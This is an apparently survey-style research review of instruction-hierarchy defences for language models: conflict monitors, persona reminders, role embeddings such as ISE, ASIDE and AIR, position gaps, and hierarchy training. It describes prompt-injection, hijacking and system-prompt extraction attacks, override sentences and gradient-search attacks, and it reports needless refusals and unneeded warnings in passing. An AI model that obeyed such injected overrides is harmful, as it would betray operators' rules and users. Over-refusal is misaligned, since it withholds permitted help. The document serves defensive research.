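Both sides of each inserted exchange came from a public chat dataset, so the replies attributed to the model weren't written under the system prompt's rule. If the rule was to write in capitals, the conversation contained up to eight of these replies in ordinary lowercase. Imitating them could account for some of the increase in failures. It could also help explain why Gemma's safety failures stayed rare, because an ordinary reply doesn't reveal an access code.

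A separate test on Gemma reduces this problem. The system prompt included "Only respond in English", and the last user message asked the model to rewrite its previous response in French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. The inserted replies were presumably in English, so copying their language would have helped Gemma follow the system prompt. But they also showed the assistant doing what the user asked, which a model can also copy.

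### Prompting the model to check

In the same test, Kariyappa and Suh asked Gemma separately whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction and whether the reply had violated one. Gemma answered both questions almost perfectly, even at lengths where it no longer followed the rule. It could therefore still find the rule in the context, but didn't apply it without a prompt to check.

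They designed two fixes based on this finding. An input monitor runs the same model on the conversation in parallel with the main reply and checks only for a conflict. If it finds one, the software discards the reply, adds a warning and starts again. An output monitor checks the draft reply against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary. For comparison, they tested a fixed warning that told the model to follow the instruction hierarchy without naming any rule.

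For rules about form, even the fixed warning sharply reduced failures. The warning contained no information about the rule, so the model must have retrieved the rule from the system prompt. The output monitor reduced these failures the most, by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, but it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

Safety conflicts were harder to repair. The fixed warning could make Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform worse, and Claude's monitors often accepted refusals that quoted the protected phrase. Claude's output monitor also gave unnecessary warnings on 20.8% of safety prompts without a conflict, while the Gemma and GPT-5.3 versions gave none.

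GPT-5.3 sometimes broke the rule even after the input monitor had explicitly warned it of a conflict. When another model repeatedly revised the user's message to get around the rule, the monitor reduced successful attempts by 45%, but it had flagged almost all the attempts that still succeeded.

### Reminding a drifting persona

A conversation can weaken an instruction even if nobody contradicts it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about a school day. Another model played the friend, who listened and asked questions. The study covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, with 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four model judges scored the student's latest messages from 0 to 54 on an 18-item clinical scale.

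Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder: the full persona description, a two-sentence reminder to follow it, and a correction written by a monitoring model for the symptoms that had faded. They gave the first two either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved by a set amount, and the correction only when the score had moved. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8, when reminders could begin.

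| Condition | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model of its persona only after it drifted had no overall advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. Restating the whole persona worked somewhat better than referring back to it, but the difference wasn't significant when Leins and colleagues analysed the two symptom levels separately.

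Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, and its effect faded quickly. With the full persona repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 over intervals without one. The 5.2-point average includes the steep fall at the start of the conversation, but the score still fell by roughly 4 points over later intervals without a reminder.

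The 87% figure for the specific correction needs caution. The monitoring model saw ratings on the same 18 items the study used to measure success, so it may have steered the student towards better scores on those items rather than a more faithful persona. The study also measured change from the student's behaviour at turn 4, not agreement with the original description. Some of the decline may be natural, since a student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again.

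In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) studied how well models follow instructions in long contexts. According to Leins and colleagues, the study found that compliance declines as conversations get longer, across several model architectures. Robinette, Hard and colleagues also tested restating the instructions, teaching, summarising the conversation and changing the attention mechanism, with improvements of up to 79%.

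Restating a rule can also help within a single long prompt. In experiments reported in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the model met fewer of its requirements as they accumulated, but repeating the instruction at the end often brought compliance back to 90–100%.

### Storing standing instructions separately

Software can also select standing instructions and put them at the front of every prompt. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for Mistral-7B. A small model looks for user messages that set a lasting rule, such as "start all responses with O", and copies them to an instruction store. The rest of the conversation goes to a second store, where each of Mistral-7B's replies is compressed into eight vectors. For each new question, the software includes the whole instruction store but only the past exchanges that resemble the question.

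The table gives scores for following such rules on part of MT-Eval, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations.

| Version | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Mistral-7B | 5.76 |
| Compressed replies only | 7.37 |
| Compressed replies and selection by similarity | 1.95 |
| Full Rhea | 8.18 |
| Rhea with every reply kept in full | 6.63 |
| Rhea with every reply discarded | 7.89 |

Selecting exchanges by similarity without an instruction store worked worse than having no memory system. A rule about the letter O has nothing in common with a question about sport, so the software tends to leave out the exchange that contains the rule.

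The instruction store preserves rules but doesn't rank them. It would keep a user's "always answer in English" just as reliably as an operator's "Always reply in French", and the model would still have to resolve the conflict.

A revised version by Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, reports improved response quality on two other models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. For Mistral-7B in conversations of over 60 turns, it gives the same quality score as the earlier version, 7.36 out of 10 compared with 6.32 for the unmodified model. But it reports an average response time of 9.4 seconds instead of the earlier 29.1, so the claims about speed are less settled than those about quality.

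### Separating the causes of drift

These studies leave at least five possible causes: the number of tokens, conflicting content, imitation of the model's own earlier replies, deference to the user, and training on short dialogues. Longer conversations usually increase several of them together. Separating them requires texts of equal length that differ in one respect. For the rule "Always reply in French", with 5,000 tokens between the rule and the final question, useful comparisons would be:

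| Comparison at equal length | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|
| French dialogue, or the same dialogue with requests for English | conflicting content |
| Earlier replies in French, or the same replies in English | imitation of its own replies |
| A request for English from the user, or from a quoted document | deference to the user |
| The same model after training on short dialogues, or on long ones | training |

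Researchers could isolate the effect of token count by varying the length of neutral text and keeping everything else the same. None of the studies in this section made the full set of comparisons, but some of their results narrow the possible explanations.

The total number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. *Instruction Capacity* describes SEQUOR, a benchmark that gives models rules to follow for 50 turns. Accuracy on a single rule fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. When the researchers replaced a rule in the middle of a conversation, accuracy returned to its initial level, though it then declined faster. The earlier text was presumably still there, so an attention head that weighted all tokens equally would have given the new rule no advantage over the old one. Accuracy may instead depend on how far back the rule appeared, or on how many replies since then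 ignored it.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that a coding agent's compliance with a standing instruction was more closely related to the number of functions the agent had written than to elapsed time or the number of turns. This also suggests that conversation length alone does not explain how well instructions hold.

The best evidence that conflicting content contributes to drift comes from the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which an agent took on its partner's style. Drift can also occur without conflict, since the persona in the study by Leins and colleagues faded while its partner only listened. Neither study compared neutral and conflicting text of the same length, so they don't show how much conflict adds to drift.

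Rhea provides some evidence for imitation, since the model followed rules better when the software discarded all earlier replies than when it kept them in full. But discarding replies also shortens the context, and nobody tested rule-following replies of the same length. Other results suggest that imitation has limits. In one group of coding runs, agents still followed the instruction 55% of the time after their first lapse, so one failure didn't make the next inevitable. One corrected reply also did little to maintain the persona.

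The evidence for deference is weaker. Leins and colleagues suggest that training models to give agreeable answers may draw them away from personas people wouldn't expect. In the English and French test, Gemma sided with the user in 38.3% of cases after a single inserted exchange, so this didn't require a long conversation. The rise to 100% after eight exchanges could reflect growing deference, greater distance from the rule, or both.

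Li and colleagues attribute drift to training, because developers had trained models to continue text or answer single messages and then used them for long conversations. They found that LLaMA2-7B attended more to the system prompt after chat training, which supports the idea that training affects drift. Leins and colleagues cite more direct evidence from 2025, when Abdulhai and colleagues reduced inconsistency by over 55% by training models on multi-turn conversations with a reward for staying in character. This shows that training can reduce drift, but not that the length of the training conversations was responsible, because there was no comparison with an equal amount of training on short dialogues.

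## Giving instructions a separate channel inside the model

An ordinary model has to use role tags, wording and position to infer who wrote each token. If that is why lower-ranked text can override higher-ranked instructions, a model that receives the source of every token directly should fail less often. Several research groups have built such models, and each one tests this explanation if it is compared with an ordinary model given the same training.

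These models still have one residual stream and the usual attention formula. The new channel carries only a label for each token. The software that assembles the prompt assigns the label, so nobody can change it by typing text that resembles a role tag.

A separate channel should be judged against a model with role tags and suitable training. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) describes two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which both use special tokens to separate instructions from data. StruQ trains the model on correct answers to prompts that contain injected instructions. SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

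### A vector added to every token

The simplest channel adds a learned vector for the token's role to its embedding. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, call this design ISE. If $E$ is the embedding table, $t_i$ the token id and $r_i$ the role, the input at position $i$ becomes:

$$x_i = E[t_i] + S[r_i]$$

The table $S$ has one row each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that adds only 16,384 parameters. In the example about Peru, the operator's "in" and the user's "in" now differ by $S[\text{system}] - S[\text{user}]$, and so does any other word that occurs in both messages. (The learned safety vectors of Peng and colleagues also live in the embedding space, but they occupy positions of their own.)

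In one experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. A second version of the data also contained injected instructions that the model had to ignore. The test attacks told the model to print the word "hacked". The table gives the percentage of replies without that word, averaged over four types of attack.

| Training data | Position of the attack | Text labels | Special tokens | Role vectors |
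|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | end of the data | 50.8 | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| Clean | start and end | 47.1 | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| With injections | end of the data | 92.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| With injections | start and end | 80.5 | 82.9 | 90.3 |

Training on injections helped more than role vectors did. It raised the score with special tokens from 50.6% to 99.2%, while role vectors alone raised it to 66.4%. But the training injections resembled the attacks at the end of the data. When attacks also appeared at the start, the score fell by 16 points with special tokens and by 9.5 with role vectors. The role vectors seem to have made the training carry over better to attacks the model had not seen.

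The role vectors lowered scores by at most about 0.6 points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares replies with reference answers. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on three datasets. One was modelled on the method of Wallace and colleagues, whose own data OpenAI could not share. Role vectors raised average resistance to injections, prompt extraction and harmful requests by up to 18.7 points. The model's compliance rate on 691 harmless requests rose by about 10 points after training on one dataset and fell slightly after training on the other two.

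Zverev and colleagues did not reproduce the gain from clean training. They trained the same Llama-2-13B with and without role vectors and used the same attacks. With attacks at the end of the data, the score rose only from 54.7% to 55.8%, and with attacks at both ends it fell from 45.4% to 45.1%. Their version of Alpaca had answers from a different model, which may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, a role vector does not reliably help unless the model is trained to use it.

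### Rotating the embeddings of data

ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} E[t_i] & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to an instruction} \\ R\,E[t_i] & \text{if it belongs to data} \end{cases}$$

The matrix $R$ takes the coordinates in pairs and turns each pair by the same angle $\theta$:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta,\; a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta)$$

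At 90 degrees this is $(-b, a)$, so the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Their inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, and both have length $\sqrt{10}$. The inner product is zero in every pair, so the data version of a word is at right angles to its instruction version. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters.

Rotating the data embeddings by a right angle doesn't put instructions and data in separate subspaces, because a full vocabulary can span the whole embedding space, and rotating the whole space gives the same space back. The network can still distinguish the roles if the embeddings share a common component. For example, take two words with the instruction vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which become (−1, 3) and (1, 3) as data. The first coordinate minus the second is 2 and 4 for the instructions, and −4 and −2 for the data, so one direction separates the roles for both words. In Llama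 3.1 8B, a linear probe separated instructions from data perfectly before the first layer.

Zverev and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with eight rotation angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees. The model separated instructions from data best at 90 degrees, scoring 71.4%, and less well as the angle moved away from 90 in either direction. In this model, being at right angles mattered more than being far apart, since the distance between a vector and its rotated copy keeps growing up to 180 degrees. At 180 degrees, (3, 1) becomes (−3, −1), which is as far from the original as a rotation can put it but lies on the same line.

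The score measures whether a model treats the same text differently in different places. Each of 9,160 test items has an instruction, some data and an unrelated extra instruction called a probe (not a linear probe). The researchers put the probe first among the instructions and then among the data, and calculate:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{probes obeyed as instructions and ignored as data}}{\text{probes obeyed as instructions}}$$

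They fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Alpaca, with no injections in the training data. The ordinary version of each model still marked the two roles with special tokens and a prompt. Here are the results for four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, role vectors | Separation, ASIDE | Obeyed as instructions, ordinary | Obeyed as instructions, ASIDE |
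|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The last two columns matter because a model can score well by ignoring most probes. A model that followed each probe with probability $p$, regardless of its role, would have a separation of $1 - p$. Mistral 7B's separation rose 44.1 points with ASIDE, the largest gain of the six models, but the share of probes it followed as instructions fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Following probes at random at that lower rate would give a separation of about 75%. Qwen3 followed more probes as instructions than before and still ignored more of them as data, so a general drop in following probes can't explain its gain.

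Separation rose by at least 12.3 points in all six models. Zverev and colleagues report that usefulness was unchanged in every model except Mistral, but Llama 3.1 8B also obeyed fewer of the probes given as instructions, 63.0% compared with 70.3%. AlpacaEval scores changed little.

ASIDE improved resistance to attacks less evenly. On one benchmark of injections in documents, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On the in-domain "hacked" attacks, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but a few models accounted for most of that drop. The rate for Qwen3 fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, although results for its ordinary version varied widely between runs, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 43.3% to 41.3%. For attacks in the user's message, ASIDE lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks and hardly at all on two others.

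The best evidence that a model that has learned to use the channel depends on the channel itself comes from an intervention after training. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with a probe in the data and gave the probe's tokens their unrotated, instruction embeddings. The model then followed the probe almost twice as often, although the words and weights were the same. The experiment doesn't show how many failures in an ordinary model come from lacking such a channel.

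### Repeating the signal at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh suspected that a role signal added only at the input has little effect deeper in the network. Their design, Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR), gives each layer its own small table of role vectors. If $h_{ij}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ on entering layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, the layer receives:

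$$h'_{ij} = h_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

AIR also adds a role vector after the last layer. With three levels, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the tables hold 33 × 3 × 4,096 numbers. That is about 0.4 million, or 0.005% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Kariyappa and Suh compared AIR with special tokens and with role vectors at the input, on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first learned to follow instructions from Alpaca, then to resist injections through either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DPO. After training, every design stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks, so the results on those attacks didn't show which design worked best.

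A much stronger attack did distinguish them. It uses the model's own gradients to search for text that makes the model print "hacked". These are its success rates in percent.

| Model | Training | Special tokens | Role vectors at the input | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
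| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report that it cut successful attacks by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with the better of the two input-only designs, but the figures in the last row give a factor of only 1.4 (4.0 divided by 2.8).

The training method mattered about as much as the channel. For Llama-3.1-8B with special tokens, replacing SFT with DPO cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 13%, even though the attack had 200 search steps against DPO models and 50 against SFT models. Keeping SFT and replacing special tokens with AIR cut it to 11.3%.

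AIR usually reduced usefulness only slightly. The main exception in the AlpacaEval comparison was Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, whose win rate fell by 4.2%. On the separation benchmark, AIR with DPO had both the best separation and usefulness. Two of the SFT models obeyed fewer legitimate instructions than a model with no such training.

### Does a role signal fade with depth?

A vector added at the input can lose influence even if no layer removes it, because its share of the rescaled residual stream shrinks as the stream grows. A role vector of length 1 makes up a tenth of a stream of length 10, but only a hundredth of a stream of length 100. Kariyappa and Suh had a related problem with Qwen, whose internal vectors are much larger than Llama's. Role vectors of the usual starting size had too little effect on Qwen's internal vectors, so the researchers started with role vectors five times larger.

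Zverev and colleagues used linear probes to look for the signal. In Llama 3.1 8B with role vectors at the input, a probe separated instructions from data perfectly before the first layer, but in later layers it did only about as well as in the ordinary model. The internal vectors of the two models also converged, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 by layer 9. With ASIDE, the probe stayed more accurate than in the other designs throughout, and the cosine similarity with the ordinary model never exceeded 0.8.

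AIR's advantage is consistent with this account, since AIR renews a signal that would otherwise fade. But the probe in the ordinary model was already fairly reliable after several layers, so the signal fades only in the sense that the role vectors stop providing a benefit, and the model still distinguishes roles. AIR's label also contains no information that the input-only label lacked, so if repeating the label helps, repetition must make it easier for later layers to use.

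Besides repeating the role signal, AIR has 33 vectors per level where ISE has one, and training can fit each vector to the directions its layer uses. AIR may also be harder to attack by gradient search for reasons unrelated to roles. Adding one shared role vector at every layer would test repetition by itself, and adding a role vector only at a middle layer would test depth. Kariyappa and Suh report neither test. They also don't compare AIR with ASIDE, whose signal enters only at the input and still lasts. The results therefore support the conclusion that a vector added once at the input is a weak signal by the later layers, but not that every input-only signal must fade.

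### What models learn when the role signal is weak

Training can make a model pass tests of role separation without teaching it to separate roles, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues showed in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built by the method of Wallace and colleagues, then gave it system prompts that required a refusal, such as one telling a finance bot not to recommend investments. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore the constraints to either the user's message or the system message.

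The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system. The original model refused 100% of the time for the user and 74% for the system. Fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to who lifted the constraint, presumably because override sentences in its training data came only from the lower-ranked source.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples with 50 different system tasks. In each example, the user's text could be read as data for the task or as a new instruction, and the right answer treated it as data. The trained model resisted many attacks it had never seen. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed, because it had learned which kinds of task to carry out regardless of which message they appeared in.

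Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this. On TensorTrust, a collection of attacks from an online game, resistance to system prompt extraction rose from 33% to 96%, and resistance to hijacking from 33% to 72%.

The improved model used a different shortcut, giving priority to whatever came first and treating everything after it alike. When Wang and colleagues put a few general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction, the model began to follow the user's attack instead, and its accuracy on a simple password task fell from 100% to below 50%. Blank tokens in place of the remarks had a similar effect. So did shifting only the position numbers of the main instruction away from the start, with the text unchanged, which shows that position itself was responsible. In Ye and colleagues' role probes, the reading for "system" also fell with distance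 from the start.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to use position to mark each token's role. If the last system token is at position $k$, they number the first user token $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$, and fine-tune the model with this gap. In the example about Peru, a gap of $d = 512$ would make the user's text start at position 520 instead of 8. The order of tokens within each message stays the same.

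| Attack | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Gandalf, ignore | 86 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 33 | 62 | 70 | 92 |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 33 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

These figures are percentages of attacks resisted after training on the original examples, without the swaps. Gandalf is another online game. The gap did little harm to performance on ordinary requests. Fine-tuning the embeddings of the role tags made almost no difference to Llama's TensorTrust scores.

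For Llama, the swapped examples helped more than the gap did, scoring 96% on extraction against 62%. But the gap doesn't require anyone to discover the shortcut first. With both the swapped examples and the gap, the models also handled remarks before the main instruction better. The position number alone doesn't identify the role, because a system prompt longer than 520 tokens also has a token at position 520.

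### Better training without a new channel

OpenAI has reported large gains on a production model from training alone. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a shrinking set of permitted replies. Starting from all possible replies, they go through the roles from highest to lowest. If $C_i$ is the set of replies that role $i$ would accept, then:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

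If the system allows only French, a user's demand for English has no effect because no answer can satisfy both, but a request for a short answer still applies.

The training tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure reflects the conflict, not the task's difficulty. A typical rule is to include the word "kiwi" or keep a PIN secret, and a short program checks whether the reply follows it. A second language model writes the conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it to be more likely to make the model break the rule. Other tasks penalise needless refusals, for example by giving the model a password and stating that it isn't confidential.

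Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way with reinforcement learning. Its average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conflicts between system and user messages from an internal test set, robustness rose from 84% to 95%, but in conflicts between system and developer messages it stayed at 86%. In ordinary conversation, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 46% to 40%. Without the training tasks that discourage needless refusal, the model's score for avoiding such refusals dropped from 95.0% to 83.1%.

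Guo and colleagues also tested the model against people who could adapt their attacks, paying 127 workers, with bounties for success, to make it break its rules. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked the replies. An attacking model using reinforcement learning made steady progress against the trained model, so the training had not removed the weakness.

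These results show that a model can improve a great deal without a separate role channel. They leave open whether it learned roles or patterns, because the conflicting messages in training always came from the lower-ranked side, an arrangement Wang and colleagues criticise. Some of the tests help distinguish the two, such as one in which the attacker's text imitates a system message. A more direct check would be to move an override sentence into the real system message, as Wang and colleagues did. The paper includes neither that check nor a version with role vectors, so it doesn't show whether a channel would have helped further.

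Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, let a logic program decide which instructions apply. Software splits the context into single instructions $I_1, \dots, I_N$, and a language model marks the pairs that contradict each other. A solver then sets $z_i$ to 1 for each instruction it keeps and 0 for each it drops, so as to maximise:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} b^{\,K - A(I_i)}\, z_i \qquad \text{with } z_i + z_j \le 1 \text{ for every contradictory pair}$$

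$A$ is 0 for system text, 1 for the user and 2 for everything else, $K$ is the number of levels, and $b$ is a large number. With $b = 10$ and $K = 3$, an operator's instruction to reply in French has a weight of 1,000, while the user's request for English and the question about Peru have weights of 100 each. Keeping French and the question gives a total of 1,100, compared with 200 for English and the question. $b$ has to be large enough for the number of instructions, since at $b = 10$ eleven user instructions would together outweigh one from the system.

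The solver can also guide the model at request time by passing it the surviving instructions and a notice about those to disregard. This moves the decision outside the shared computation, but it still relies on a neural network to detect contradictions. Checking instructions in pairs can also miss a conflict among three. For example, a reply can follow any two of these instructions but not all three: be one sentence long, keep every sentence under ten words, and name twelve cities.

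To avoid running the solver each time, Yang and colleagues train the model to prefer replies that obey the higher-ranked instruction over those that obey the lower one. They report that the model does better on rule following, tool use and safety when instructions conflict, and that its usefulness remains competitive otherwise. They focus on everyday disagreements, such as a system prompt that requires JSON and a user who wants plain text, which most work on prompt injection leaves out.

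Other methods work within the existing architecture. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains on pairs of text-processing instructions and produces both the right and wrong answers by running a program for each. It also describes FocalLoRA (2025), which finds the attention heads that respond to conflicts and adapts only those.

### Objections to the separate channel

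The experiments with role vectors and rotations used open models of at most 13 billion parameters. Most started from base models, which received far less training than a commercial chat model, so there was more room for improvement. A channel that helps a model that fails in half of conflicts may add little to one that fails in 2% of them. None of the studies added a channel to a model that already had strong hierarchy training.

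Tests with fixed attacks can also overstate protection, since an attacker can change the attack and try again. Wu and colleagues concede that role vectors offer limited robustness against attacks that adapt to the model. Kariyappa and Suh used such an attack, but they do not guarantee that a longer or better search would fail.

The hierarchy has more levels than most of these designs. ASIDE has two, instructions and data. AIR has three, but one is for the model's own replies, and the system and the user share the top level, so neither design distinguishes an operator's instructions from a user's. ASIDE's tests of attacks by users treated the whole user message as data, which would not work in a chat product because the model should normally do what the user asks. ISE gives system and user text different vectors, but even with perfect labels, the model still has to determine whether the two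 sets of instructions conflict.

Rotation could handle more than two levels. With coordinates in groups of four, it can turn (3, 1, 0, 0) into (−1, 3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, −1) or (0, 0, 1, 3), and all four vectors are at right angles to one another. Zverev and colleagues leave such designs to future work.

All these channels depend on correct labels from whoever deploys the model. An email program can label every incoming message as data. But if a user pastes an email into a request, the software labels the whole request, including the email, as an instruction. ASIDE's intervention experiment suggests how much such a mistake matters, because giving injected text the wrong label almost doubled the rate at which the model followed it.

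A separate channel also does not stop dilution, the problem that split-softmax and reminders address, if it only gives system tokens a fixed advantage in attention scores. The experiments with ISE, ASIDE and AIR all used single exchanges, so there is no evidence about how well the labels keep working over a long conversation.

None of these papers reports that a leading developer uses a separate role channel in a released model. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI cite ISE as related work, but their own gains came from new training data.
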